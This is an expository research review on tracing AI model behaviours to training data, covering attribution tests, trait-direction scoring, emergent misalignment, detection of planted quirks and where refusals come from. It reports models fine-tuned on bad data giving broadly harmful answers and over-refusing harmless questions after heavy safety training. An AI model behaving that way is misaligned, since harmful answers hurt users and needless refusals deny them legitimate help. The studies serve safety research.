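No method in the table works through a chat window or a paid interface that returns only text. Outsiders studying an open-weight model such as Llama or Qwen lack the original data and the intermediate checkpoints, so, as Quirke and colleagues point out, they can apply unrolling only to fine-tuning they carry out themselves. They can still use the published weights to score any document they have, but a high score doesn't show that the developer trained on it. Garima and colleagues note that their formula also scores texts that were never in the training set. For such a text, the score estimates the effect it would have had if the developer had trained on it. Only the developer's records can establish whether a document was used.

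## Checking attribution scores against retrained models

An attribution method scores every training example, and the highest-scoring examples usually look plausible. Park and colleagues warn that judging a method by reading these examples is subjective and unreliable. They also distrust indirect tests, such as whether a method can find mislabelled examples, because the results depend too much on the task. A score is in effect a prediction of how the model would behave if its training data changed, so the direct test is to change the data, retrain the model and compare its behaviour with the prediction.

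### The linear datamodeling score

The standard version of this test is the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which Park and colleagues introduced. The tester draws $m$ random subsets $S_1,\dots,S_m$ of the training data, all the same size, and trains a new model on each. Write $f(S_j)$ for the behaviour of the model trained on $S_j$, and $\tau_i$ for the score that the attribution method gives to example $i$. The method's prediction for a subset is the sum of the scores of the examples in it, and

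$$\text{LDS}=\rho\Big(\big\{f(S_j)\big\}_{j=1}^{m},\ \Big\{\sum_{i\in S_j}\tau_i\Big\}_{j=1}^{m}\Big).$$

Here $\rho$ is Spearman's rank correlation. It is 1 if the predictions rank the subsets in the same order as the retrained models do, about 0 if the two orders are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The tester repeats the calculation for many prompts and averages the results.

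Suppose the training set has four documents, and a method scores their effects on refusals as 5, 3, 2 and 1. There are six ways to choose half of the documents for training.

| Documents used (invented example) | Predicted: sum of scores | Actual refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 8 | 60% |
| 1 and 3 | 7 | 70% |
| 1 and 4 | 6 | 50% |
| 2 and 3 | 5 | 30% |
| 2 and 4 | 4 | 40% |
| 3 and 4 | 3 | 20% |

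The predicted order is right except for two swaps between neighbours, so four subsets are each one rank out of place. The squared rank differences add up to 4, and Spearman's formula gives $1-\frac{6\times4}{6\times35}\approx0.89$.

Real tests need far more models. The benchmarks in *dattri* (2024), a software library, use 50 models, each trained on a random half of the data. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) uses 100 subsets and trains several models on each. Retraining the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 Think 50 times on half the data would cost around $69 million at the prices Ettinger and colleagues give, if halving the data halves the cost. Testers therefore compute the LDS on small models and hope that the results hold for large ones.

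The LDS measures how well the predictions are ordered, not whether their sizes are right, so multiplying every score in the example by 100 would leave it at 0.89. A high LDS therefore can't support a statement such as "deleting this document would cut the refusal rate by five points".

Adding up scores also fails when documents have an effect only in combination. Suppose a model learns to refuse only if it is trained on one document on the subject (1 or 2) and one that demonstrates refusing (3 or 4). Four of the six possible pairs produce refusals and two do not. All four documents are equally important, so a fair method gives them equal scores. Every pair then has the same sum, and the LDS is undefined. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) makes the same point with six subsets, four worth 1 and two worth 0, where predicting the value of each subset directly gives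 a perfect correlation.

For dispositions, the most serious problem may be that random subsets almost never remove a whole source. If a source contains 1,000 refusals, a random half of the data will almost always keep between 450 and 550 of them. A method could therefore do well on the LDS and still be wrong about how the model would behave if trained without the source. Drawing subsets of sources instead of examples would fix this, but few developers could afford enough retrainings.

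### Why two training runs disagree

Training is partly random, so two runs on the same data end with different weights and gradients. An influence function can therefore rank the same documents differently in each run.

Randomness makes every attribution method look worse than it is. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, work out by how much. If a tester trains $R$ models on each subset and averages their behaviour, then

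$$\text{measured correlation}=\frac{\text{true correlation}}{\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}},$$

where $\lambda$ is the variance between runs on the same subset divided by the variance that comes from changing the subset. The formula is for ordinary correlation, but noise pulls the rank version towards zero as well. For a small image classifier, Vary and colleagues estimate $\lambda$ at 3.43. A perfect method would then score only about 0.48 with one run per subset and 0.77 with five. For GPT-2 fine-tuned on a small text dataset, $\lambda$ is 0.39, and the same method would score about 0.85 and 0.96. A low score may therefore reflect noisy training more than a bad method. Vary and colleagues estimate the noise from as few as two runs per subset and correct for it, which matches the accuracy of the usual five-run test with two to five times fewer retrainings.

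The problem is worse for single examples, because removing one changes so little. Earlier researchers found that influence functions failed to predict the results of leave-one-out retraining, and some concluded that the method does not work for neural networks. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* argues that leave-one-out is "not broken, just noisy". On this view, a dataset determines a range of possible models and each training run produces one of them at random, so an attribution method should be expected to predict how removing an example shifts that range, not the outcome of a particular run.

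Removing a document can change how much a model's behavior varies between training runs without changing the average. Suppose every run with a certain document produces a model that refuses 50% of the time, while without it half the runs produce models that refuse 20% of the time and the other half 80%. The average refusal rate is 50% either way, so the LDS, which compares averages, would not detect the effect. The effect would still matter a great deal to a developer who trains only one model. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* reports a case in a small regression problem where removing one data point barely changed the average prediction but made the predictions vary much more between runs.

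The same paper gives influence functions a firmer mathematical basis. It proves that differentiating through a whole training run gives nearly the same answer as the influence formula, even when the loss has several low points. The proof assumes that training continues until it settles in one of them and that some technical conditions hold. In a small experiment, the correlation between the two answers rose to about 90% late in training. Large language models may never settle in a low point, since their developers stop training early.

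In reinforcement learning, removing an example can also change the answers the model later learns from, and *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) counts that change as part of the example's effect.

### Removal tests and planted data

A removal test takes less compute than the LDS. The investigator deletes the examples with the highest scores, retrains, and checks whether the behaviour weakens. The result means little without a comparison, so the investigator also retrains after deleting the same number of random examples. Deleting examples chosen by a keyword search is a harder and more useful comparison, because almost any method that finds text on the right subject will do better than random deletion.

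Redundancy can make a good method fail this test. When Chen and colleagues left out the most influential text, the attention heads they were studying developed anyway. A bad method can also pass, because deleting a large enough share of the text on a subject will usually change how the model treats that subject, even if the method ranked the individual texts wrongly.

In a planted-data test, the investigator adds a known cause and checks whether the method finds it. Wang, Efros and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models*, tuned an image generator towards a chosen picture and used it to produce new images. Because the picture was known to have influenced these images, a good method should pick it out from the rest of the training data, which a random guess would do about once in a million tries.

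With text, the investigator must also check that the model learned from what was planted. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Oba and colleagues (2024) added invented words to models' training text. The models learned the grammar of a new word from sentences that showed it directly, but not from sentences that only implied it. A tester who assumed that every planted sentence had an effect would have marked down an attribution method for correctly giving the second kind a low score.

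Planted data are also easier to find than most real causes, because they are distinctive and nothing else in the training set has the same effect. A method that can find one unusual picture may still fail to find the origins of a cautious tone that a model learned from thousands of ordinary documents.

### Grammar and facts with the evidence removed

Sindlinger and colleagues use material already in the training data and retrain to confirm that it mattered. They choose a property, such as a grammatical pattern, and train one model on all the data and another on the same data without the sentences their filters identify as having that property. They then take the test questions that the first model gets right and the second gets wrong, and check whether influence functions lead back to the removed sentences.

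They trained GPT-2-type models with up to 356 million weights on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. Each grammar question pairs a correct sentence with an incorrect one, and the model passes if it assigns the correct one a higher probability, so guessing gives 50%. The first pattern tested is which quantity words can follow "there" ("There are few cars", not "There are all cars"). The second is the use of words such as "anymore", which normally need a negative or a question. The third is word order in questions ("Which girls ran?", not "Which ran girls?"), and the fourth is the choice of reflexive ("The boy hurt himself", not "herself").

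The researchers compared TrackStar and K-FAC with GradSim, which measures how similar the gradients are and leaves out the Hessian. Each method searched five million sentences for those that favoured the correct sentence over the incorrect one. Precision is the share of the top ten results that contained the pattern. These are the figures for the models with 5.6 billion training tokens:

| Pattern | Accuracy, all data | Accuracy, pattern removed | GradSim precision | TrackStar precision | K-FAC precision |
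|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity words after "there" | 98.1% | 91.3% | 76.7% | 77.8% | 85.5% |
| Words like "anymore" | 86.0% | 54.0% | 34.5% | 45.2% | 50.9% |
| Word order in questions | 58.7% | 44.5% | 37.1% | 15.4% | 50.4% |
| Reflexives | 75.0% | 49.9% | 11.9% | 20.1% | 30.3% |

K-FAC did best on all four patterns, but the first was the only one where most of its results clearly contained what the model had learned from. BM25, a standard keyword search, scored 100% on reflexives, which depend on a handful of words. It scored about the same as K-FAC on word order in questions and worse on the other two patterns.

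Low precision does not always mean the attribution scores are wrong, because many of the remaining results contained related evidence. For example, a sentence like "the boy hurt his knee" can help a model learn that "himself" goes with "boy". Sindlinger and colleagues did not retrain without these sentences, so they can't say how much each one mattered. They cite a removal test by Dai and colleagues (2026) on 15 grammatical patterns, in which deleting the most influential sentences that lacked the pattern lowered accuracy more than deleting the same number of random sentences.

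For reflexives and words like "anymore", the search worked much less well when it used only the correct sentence, without comparing it with the incorrect one. For a refusal, the equivalent search would look for training data that favour the refusal over a helpful answer to the same prompt. Searching with the refusal alone may mostly find text on the same subject.

Facts were harder to trace. Sindlinger and colleagues trained a model on Wikipedia and tested it on facts that link two names, such as a country and its capital. The model learned 659 of the 3,221 facts that Wikipedia supported well enough to learn. They then retrained it without any sentence that mentioned both names from one of those 659 facts, and also removed other mentions of the rarer names. The retrained model still got 398 of the 659 right, perhaps by guessing common answers or inferring them from related facts. For the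 261 facts it lost, at most 26% of the top ten results mentioned both names. With K-FAC, 66% mentioned only one. This method also favoured very short fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", probably because it scales every gradient to the same length.

The main weakness is that the researchers used only one random seed per setting. The two models in each pair started from the same weights but saw their training text in different orders, so some differences between them are due to chance. On reflexives, the model trained on all the data was right and the other wrong on 354 of 1,000 questions, but the reverse happened on 103, which the researchers can't explain. If chance accounts for many of those 103, it probably accounts for some of the 354 as well, and an attribution method would have had nothing to find for those questions. The filters were also imperfect. In a hand-checked sample,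 the filter for word order in questions caught only 62% of the sentences it should have.

### Images that no single artist explains

Even a perfect attribution method can find nothing if no single source made a difference. In *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable* (*Nature Communications*, August 2026), Dai and Gifford tested how often this happens in diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing random noise.

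To avoid retraining for every image they wanted to remove, researchers built each generator from many separately trained components and averaged the components' predictions. Four components, for example, form six pairs, so each of six training images can go to a different pair. To remove an image, the researchers switched off the two components trained on it. Each of the other images had gone to a different pair, so at least one remaining component was trained on it. The number of components needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of images, so this works for large training sets.

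Dai and Gifford generated an image, then regenerated it with the same random noise and prompt, if any, leaving out one training image at a time. They recorded the largest change from any removal. Across 24 generators trained on between 256 and 162,770 images, this largest change shrank as the training set grew. The same happened when they removed every photograph of one person or every work by one artist, although they tested removal by artist on only two of the 24 generators.

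A generator trained on 1,336 artworks produced an image whose closest match in the training data was a painting by either Robert Campin or Rogier van der Weyden. Removing Campin's works from the training data led to a clearly different image. Another generator, trained on 50,000 artworks, produced an image that most resembled a landscape by Thomas Jones, but removing all of Jones's works left the image largely unchanged, so the resemblance was not evidence of influence.

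The researchers also checked whether their design had caused the effect. They trained 1,282 ordinary diffusion models on small sets of handwritten digits, leaving out one image each time, and found the same decline as the sets grew from 256 to 1,024 images. The decline also appeared when they removed a fixed fraction of the data, so it does not occur simply because one image is a smaller part of a larger set.

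In MIT's *When AI art has no author*, Gifford says that the method shows "that the results don't change". The paper supports the weaker claim that the changes become small. Even in a test with pure black-and-white digits, only 14 of 3,731 generated images stayed identical whichever training image the researchers removed. Dai and Gifford also note that commercial image generators produce near-copies of training images at a rate of about one in a million, and a near-copy may well be attributable.

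They did not test language models, but they suspect that redundancy in the data causes the effect. If so, it should appear in other kinds of model too. The 398 facts that survived in the Wikipedia experiment are consistent with this. A disposition is probably even harder to trace to one document than a fact is, because a model can learn it from so many documents. Anyone who claims that a particular article or author made a chatbot cautious should therefore have evidence from retraining the model without that text, and will probably find that removing it changes almost nothing.

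The result is much weaker evidence about larger groups of data, and Dai and Gifford say that it does not rule out tracing outputs to them. *GUDA* estimates the effect of removing a whole artistic style or category of object from an image generator, using a short period of extra training instead of full retraining. In the grammar experiments, removing every sentence the filters caught lowered accuracy by up to 32 points in the largest models. A developer could test refusals in the same way by removing Olmo 3's three collections of safety prompts.

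## Scoring training data by a trait's direction inside the model

Influence functions usually measure a training example's effect on the probability of one particular response, which works better for tracing a fact than a disposition. If the response is flattering, for example, a training example can score highly because it shares the response's subject, format or vocabulary. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a model fine-tuned on extreme political opinions. Asked how to get revenge, the model recommended buying a weapon and mentioned identity checks, privacy and freedom-of-speech laws. Ordinary influence functions traced this answer to training text about legal terms, tax relief and food. When the researchers instead searched for text that strengthened an "evil" trait in the model, the top results were about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime.

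### From responses to a ranking

As a model processes text, each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers, known as activations. Many traits correspond to a direction in these numbers. Pushing the activations one way makes the model more flattering, for example, and pushing them the other way makes it less so. An investigator can use such a direction to score training data:

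1. Collect some responses that show the trait and some that don't. Another model can write both sets.
2. Run them all through the model and average the activations at one layer over each set. The difference between the two averages is the trait direction, $v$.
3. Score each training example by how far it points, or would push the model, along $v$.
4. Rank the examples and remove those with the highest scores.
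5. Retrain, measure the trait again, and compare the result with a model retrained after random removal.

The direction itself needs checking, because a large enough push in any direction might change a model's behavior. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) compares real trait directions in Olmo 3 with random directions and with directions computed after shuffling the labels on the responses. The real directions changed the trait three to ten times as much as the other two, which had almost no effect.

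There are several ways to do the third step. The simplest, which Kowal and colleagues call the vector filter, takes the dot product of $v$ with the example's average activations. Its weakness is that an example can score highly even if the model would have responded that way anyway, in which case training on it teaches little. Projection difference, from the 2025 paper *Persona Vectors*, corrects for this. For a prompt $x$ with training response $y$, the model writes its own response $y'$, and the score is

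$$v\cdot\big(a(x,y)-a(x,y')\big),$$

where $a$ stands for the average activations. Suppose $v$ is a direction for flattery:

| Training example (invented) | Training response along $v$ | Model's own response along $v$ | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praise for a user's poem | 2.5 | 2.4 | 0.1 |
| Praise for a user's faulty proof | 1.5 | 0.2 | 1.3 |

The vector filter ranks the poem first, while projection difference ranks the proof first because the model would have praised the poem anyway but would have corrected the proof. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) recommends projection difference for screening data before training and notes that it can catch examples that ordinary content filters miss.

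Concept Influence, the method of Kowal and colleagues, keeps the influence function but changes the behaviour it measures. In place of the probability of a response, it uses the strength of the trait in the activations:

$$\mathcal{I}_v(z)=-\nabla_\theta\big(v\cdot a(x,\theta)\big)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z,\theta).$$

The method still needs test text $x$, so the researchers use the responses that a judge model rated highest for the trait. The wording of those responses matters less than before, because the gradient is now computed for the trait rather than for the exact tokens.

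Kowal and colleagues show that projection difference and the vector filter, which take less compute, are simplified versions of this formula. Both scores replace the Hessian with the identity matrix and ignore how a change in the weights affects different texts differently. The remaining term measures how strongly the training example pulls the activations along $v$. Projection difference approximates this pull with the difference between the training response and the model's own response, while the vector filter uses the training response alone. These simplifications are drastic, and the two scores agree more with each other than with ordinary influence functions. But they need only the model as it was before fine-tuning, so a developer can screen a dataset without training on it.

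### Probes, autoencoders and judges

A linear probe, a simple classifier that separates the two sets of responses by their activations, also yields a direction. To use either the probe or the averaged difference, the investigator must name the trait in advance.

A sparse autoencoder may help an investigator find a trait nobody thought to look for. It is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. Many features match a recognisable concept, such as tax law or apology. The investigator can check which features a dataset would strengthen. However, someone has to train the autoencoder first, and it may split one trait across several narrow features.

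An LLM judge is a language model that reads each training example and rates how likely it is to teach the behaviour. The judge needs no access to the model under study.

Kowal and colleagues timed four methods on 1,000 examples. The vector filter took 57 seconds and projection difference took 142. Concept Influence took 1,170 seconds and ordinary influence functions took 1,161, not counting the time to approximate the inverse Hessian. Goodfire, a company that sells tools for examining the inside of models, compared three methods on about 378,000 preference pairs. It was tracing why OLMo 2 complied with certain harmful requests, which the next section covers. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* puts the cost of scoring the whole dataset at about $30 for a probe, $320 for a gradient method and $500 for an LLM judge. The $30 excludes building the probe, for which Goodfire started from 8,000 prompts,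 sampled 100 responses to each of two versions of every prompt from two checkpoints, and had another model score them all. The probe did best when Goodfire removed 30,000 pairs, but the other two methods did better at the smallest removal size.

| Method | What the investigator needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Probe or averaged difference | Training data, weights from before training, examples with and without the trait | Finds only traits chosen in advance |
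| Sparse autoencoder | Training data, weights, a trained autoencoder | May split one trait into many features |
| LLM judge | Training data, a written description of the trait | Gives the same scores whichever model is under study |
| Influence function or Concept Influence | Training data, weights from after training | Needs a gradient for every example |

### Emergent misalignment as a test case

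In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write insecure code and found that the models also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. Other researchers have since produced the same effect with bad medical advice and other narrow datasets. This effect, in which narrow bad training data makes a model behave badly in general, is called emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) defines it more strictly, requiring that the bad behaviour increase because of fine-tuning, appear on prompts outside the subject of the training data, and have content from outside that subject.

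*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence about its cause. Harmless versions of the same datasets don't have a comparable effect, so fine-tuning alone can't explain it. The insecure code also didn't have the effect when the training prompts stated that it was for teaching. One hypothesis is that the model learned something like a harmful character in earlier training, and that strengthening it is an easy way to fit the bad examples.

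Emergent misalignment is a convenient test for attribution because the investigator knows which data caused it and the resulting behaviour resembles a disposition. Shared wording is also less useful for tracing the behaviour to its source, since bad career advice in the training data has few words in common with an answer about what the model would do as ruler of the world.

Emergent misalignment is also an imperfect test case. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced the effect but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the datasets. Earlier work had reported that a little good data quickly reverses the misalignment, but most of this quick reversal disappeared once they controlled for response length. An attribution method might therefore be detecting something as shallow as length. The effect depends on the model as well as the data. Zhang, Weckauff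 and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, used the model's activations on test questions before the narrow fine-tuning to partly predict which questions would later get misaligned answers. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* warns that two models with the same misalignment rate may misbehave in entirely different ways, so a method that lowers the rate may still leave some kinds of bad behaviour in place.

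### Filtering out the bad half

Kowal and colleagues used four datasets, covering political opinions, medical advice, computer code and school mathematics. Half the examples in each were sound and half were bad (conspiracy theories, dangerous advice, security holes or incorrect working). They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on each dataset, scored the examples with four methods, removed those with the highest or lowest scores, and retrained. A judge model then rated how "evil" the models' responses were on a scale from 0 to 100.

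All the methods found examples that mattered, and Concept Influence did best on every dataset. Training on the top 10–20% of examples could produce a more evil model than training on all of them. For insecure code, training on the full dataset gave a score of about 1%, and training on the selected examples gave about 10%.

The advantage of Concept Influence was less consistent elsewhere. For flattery in the same model, projection difference did best on opinions and medical advice. For Llama 3.1 8B, the vector filter often did well, and all the methods that used a trait direction beat ordinary influence functions. The scores that need less compute were least reliable when the training data looked nothing like the trait. On the mathematics dataset, where the bad examples contained only faulty reasoning, the vector filter sometimes failed completely to find them. Kowal and colleagues therefore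 recommend gradient methods when the training data is very different from the behaviour, and the methods that need less compute when the two are similar.

They also tried data that nobody had designed to be harmful, conversations that people wrote for the OpenAssistant project. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on all of the English conversations raised its score for following instructions from 38 to 67, and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Fine-tuning on just the 5% that the vector filter rated safest gave the same instruction score and an evil score of 0.8. Some of this improvement may come from training on less data, because the evil score rose with the amount of data. The evil scores are also so close to zero that the practical difference is small.

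In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee tested an LLM judge against the other methods, which the earlier experiments did not do. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice into 6,000 ordinary conversations, and each method chose 6,000 examples to remove before retraining.

| Method | Risky-advice examples removed | Misaligned responses after retraining |
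|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0 | 18.72% |
| Random | 3,019 | 13.94% |
| Influence functions (EK-FAC) | 4,249 | 12.15% |
| Similar shift in activations | 4,058 | 6.14% |
| Linear probe | 4,583 | 2.65% |
| LLM judge | 5,837 | 0.00% |

The judge easily outperformed the other methods, as one might expect, since reckless financial advice is easy to tell from ordinary chat. Influence functions removed slightly more of the bad advice than the activation method did but left twice as much misalignment, which is harder to explain. The cause may be chance differences between training runs, or some bad examples may contribute more to misalignment than others.

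### Which bad advice matters most

Paulo and colleagues tested the second possibility with datasets in which every example was bad. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 on 5,900 pieces of wrong or unsafe advice about cars, careers or education. A judge model then scored ten responses to each of 44 questions, which ranged from everyday problems to views on humanity. The researchers used the Bergson library's judge-weighted gradients, rather than a trait direction, to look for the training examples that favoured misaligned responses over aligned ones. They repeated each filtering experiment 12 times, with different starting weights and data orders.

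After training on all the career advice, the model gave misaligned responses about 45% of the time. Removing a random 20% of the examples made almost no difference. Removing the 20% with the most influence lowered the rate to about 40%, and removing the 20% with the least raised it to almost 55%. The lowest-ranked examples had apparently been diluting the effect of the others.

But they were not harmless. Training on a random 5% of the data produced slightly more misalignment than training on all of it. When the researchers selected the 5%, the misalignment rate ranged from about 20% to 60%, depending on which examples they chose. The data are redundant in the same way as sources A and B. The examples differ in how much they influence the misalignment, and no small group of them is responsible for it.

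WildGuard, a classifier for harmful content, performed much worse on these datasets. Removing the career advice it scored as most harmful had no significant effect. But when the researchers mixed good advice with bad, WildGuard separated the two almost perfectly, and filtering by its scores changed the misalignment rate about as much as filtering by influence. This helps to explain why the judge succeeded in Rosser and Lee's test. A judge can find the bad source in a mixture, but it may be less able to tell which parts of a bad source matter most.

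Paulo and colleagues could not explain what makes an example influential. They had a language model rate the advice for wrongness, potential harm, subtlety, overconfidence and the vulnerability of the user. The influential examples tended to be more overconfident and more clearly wrong, but selecting data by these ratings changed the misalignment rate less than selecting by influence. The length of an example predicted little, which partly answers the worry Rao and colleagues raise. Part of the difference in misalignment may come from how well the model learned the bad advice. After training on the least influential 20%, the model gave bad advice on the original subject slightly under 80% of the time, compared with about 95% for the full dataset.

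The ranking also depended on the model. Influence scores from two training runs of the same model correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. Scores from different models mostly correlated at 0.3 to 0.6 for car advice, and sometimes negatively for careers and education. Filtering Olmo's data with another model's scores generally worked less well than using Olmo's own. An outsider who studies a secret model through an open substitute could therefore pick the wrong examples, even with the right dataset.

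### Forecasting the effects of preference training

Goodfire's researchers tried to predict what a preference dataset would teach a model before training on it. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, and Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* presents it as part of the company's product for model developers. The researchers used Dolci, the preference data behind Olmo 3. The version they studied has about 260,000 pairs of answers. They worked mostly with Llama 3.1 8B, which they had already fine-tuned on Dolci's example conversations.

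They first ran both answers in every pair through a sparse autoencoder and grouped features that tend to appear together into broader concepts. They then sorted the pairs into groups by the concepts in either answer, regardless of which answer the dataset preferred. Within each group, they measured how much more common a concept was in the preferred answers than in the rejected ones, and compared that gap with the gap in the rest of the dataset. They made this comparison because preferred answers may be longer throughout the dataset, and longer answers activate more features of every kind. They predict that training will strengthen the concepts that are more common in the preferred answers by this measure.

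To test the forecast, Bhalla and colleagues carried out the preference training, sampled responses from the model before and after, and measured how much each concept had changed. The forecasts accounted for 90% of the variation in the actual changes ($R^2 = 0.9$). A second version, which predicts changes for particular kinds of prompt, such as questions about physics, had an $R^2$ of 0.58. They suggest that it did worse because many of these kinds of prompt make up only about 0.1% of the data, too little to change the model noticeably.

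The 0.9 result is impressive but narrow, because the forecast and the measurement both came from the autoencoder, and the test prompts came from Dolci itself. A change that the autoencoder doesn't represent would not affect the result.

Separate tests of particular behaviours are therefore valuable. The forecasts indicated that training on Dolci would make the model more willing to comply with unsafe requests, and standard safety tests confirmed it. The forecasts also pointed to several odd changes. After training, the model lavishly praised users who sent it profound-sounding nonsense about physics, although its general tendency to flatter hardly changed. It added more web links to answers on sensitive subjects, and almost all of the links were invented. It became better at recognising which benchmark a question came from. It also became more likely to write fan fiction in which characters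 pass gas in a pond and kill the fish, which few developers would think to test for. Bhalla and colleagues chose these cases because they were striking, so the cases don't show how often such forecasts are wrong.

Preventing the behaviours was harder than predicting them. The researchers tried removing data, changing the training objective and adjusting activations during training. The best intervention for each of the physics, links, benchmark and fan-fiction behaviours reduced it on average, but only the reduction in invented links was statistically reliable. Preference training still strengthened the fan-fiction behaviour after the researchers filtered fan fiction out of the preference data. They then found a much larger set of similar stories in the earlier fine-tuning data. They suspect that preference training amplified a behaviour the model already had, and that related examples the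 filter missed contributed.

When the researchers used a linear probe to reduce one kind of formatting, such as bold text, other kinds also became rarer. The probe may have learned a general direction for formatted text. Autoencoder features were more specific but removed less of the targeted formatting.

A developer can run this kind of analysis on its own data, but outsiders can do so only if the developer publishes much more than is usual. Ai2 (2026), the institute that makes Olmo, says Goodfire relied on the individual preferred and rejected answers, checkpoints from between the training stages, training recipes and evaluations.

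### Tracing a component of the model

Mechanistic Data Attribution replaces the usual loss on a test text with a measure of how well one component performs its function, and it counts only the gradients for that component's weights. Chen and colleagues used it to study induction heads, the attention heads that continue repeated patterns.

The top 10% of training samples supplied up to half of the total influence, so influence was uneven but far from concentrated in a few samples. Samples that influenced one induction head also tended to influence the others, so the method seems to have found data that help models learn the skill in general. The influential samples were spread evenly through training, although the heads appeared suddenly. When the researchers blocked learning from 95% of the samples during that period, the heads still began to develop.

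Chen and colleagues then had a language model describe the patterns in the influential samples and write programs to generate more text like them. Adding this synthetic text raised the scores for induction heads by about 10–16% in four small models. Data from the smallest model worked better on the largest model than the largest model's own data. In the bad-advice experiments, by contrast, scores transferred poorly, perhaps because copying a repeated pattern is more uniform than misbehaving.

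For dispositions, the method would need a component already shown to control the trait. It would also miss data that affect the trait through other parts of the model, because it measures only the direct effect on that component. For OLMo 2 models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights, the researchers inspected only the top samples and did no retraining.

### Whether planted traits are too easy to find

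Researchers plant traits because, as *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) explains, real training corpora have no record of which examples caused a behaviour. But a planted trait usually comes from short, intense training on a single theme, and it may be much easier to detect in the activations than a trait acquired in ordinary training.

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested this concern in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They trained 61 small models, with about a billion weights each, to have one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in military conversations. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. In the most realistic method, they worked the quirk into OLMo 2's own preference data and repeated the preference-training stage. They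 tried to detect the quirks with four tools that read activations. One of these, the activation oracle, is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

How easily the tools could find a quirk depended heavily on how the model had acquired it. Quirks from the realistic method were nearly always the hardest or second hardest to find with two of the tools, including the oracle. The researchers also trained 96 models on the outputs of models with quirks, choosing a different base model each time to avoid the hidden transfer of traits discussed in a later section. They identified the quirk with the oracle 16.3% of the time in these models, compared with 41.1% in the models they had trained directly.

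Adding unrelated text did not reliably make the quirk harder to find. In eight comparisons using the oracle, mixing in an equal amount of such text made the quirk substantially harder to find in two cases, easier in two, and about the same in four. Kowal and colleagues' half-and-half datasets may therefore be no more realistic than purely bad ones.

Szablewski and colleagues tested tools for discovering an unknown quirk. Ranking training examples for a known trait is easier, because the investigator has the training data and a description of the trait. The models in their study were also small, and the quirks were harmless. But trait-direction methods use the same activations as those tools, so good results on narrowly trained models are weak evidence about ordinary post-training.

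Results on ordinary data are mixed. Goodfire's forecasts held up on Dolci, a dataset made to train a real assistant. Rosser and Lee applied their methods to a sample of Olmo 3's ordinary fine-tuning data. Their judge and probe had almost eliminated emergent misalignment in the planted mixture, but on this sample they were mostly no better than removing examples at random at reducing broad habits such as bold formatting, with refusal the main exception.

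## Where refusals come from

Only some of a model's refusals come from safety data. Developers usually teach refusals on purpose and keep the examples in labelled safety datasets, so refusals should be easier to trace than most dispositions. But many models decline some harmful requests after pretraining alone, and later training on other subjects can add or remove refusals.

### Blocks outside the model

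A chatbot can decline a request that the model itself would have answered. Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, describe the usual defences as a combination of training and separate filters. They note that when someone publishes a new way around them, safety teams often tighten the filters, which then block more harmless requests. This makes the service more cautious without any change to the model's weights.

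The system prompt, standing instructions placed before the user's message, can have just as large an effect. In a comment on *Base LLMs refuse too* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024), one author describes a test of Pythia 12B, a model with no training as an assistant. The model refused 13% of harmful requests given in a plain question-and-answer format. It refused all of them when the prompt opened with a line about a curious user and a helpful, polite assistant, although that line does not mention safety.

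Someone with access only to a company's chat service often can't tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a filter. To study the effect of training data, an investigator therefore has to run the weights directly, with no filter and with the same system prompt every time.

### How developers teach a model to refuse

In supervised fine-tuning, developers mix harmful requests paired with refusals into the ordinary examples. Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, measured how many such pairs it takes to teach a model to refuse. They collected 2,000 questions that people had written to provoke harmful answers, reworded them as instructions, and had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo write safe responses, most of which were refusals. They fine-tuned three models with 7 or 13 billion weights on 20,000 ordinary examples plus 100 to 2,000 of these pairs.

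When trained without safety examples, the 7-billion-weight LLaMA gave unsafe responses to 44 of the 50 malicious instructions that the researchers checked by hand. Harmfulness began to fall with 100 safety examples, and 500 to 1,000 reduced it substantially without a clear loss of general ability. With 2,000, the model was overcautious on more than half of 50 harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill weeds.

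Both the subject and the form of the examples mattered. Models trained on the original questions complied with harmful instructions more often than models trained on the reworded versions. An investigator who matched training data to refusals by subject alone would miss this difference.

Preference training teaches a model to refuse through comparisons between answers. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's annotators chose the answer they preferred from each pair, and a reward model learned to predict their choices so that it could score further answers automatically. Meta treated helpfulness and safety separately because detailed instructions for making a weapon can be helpful but unsafe.

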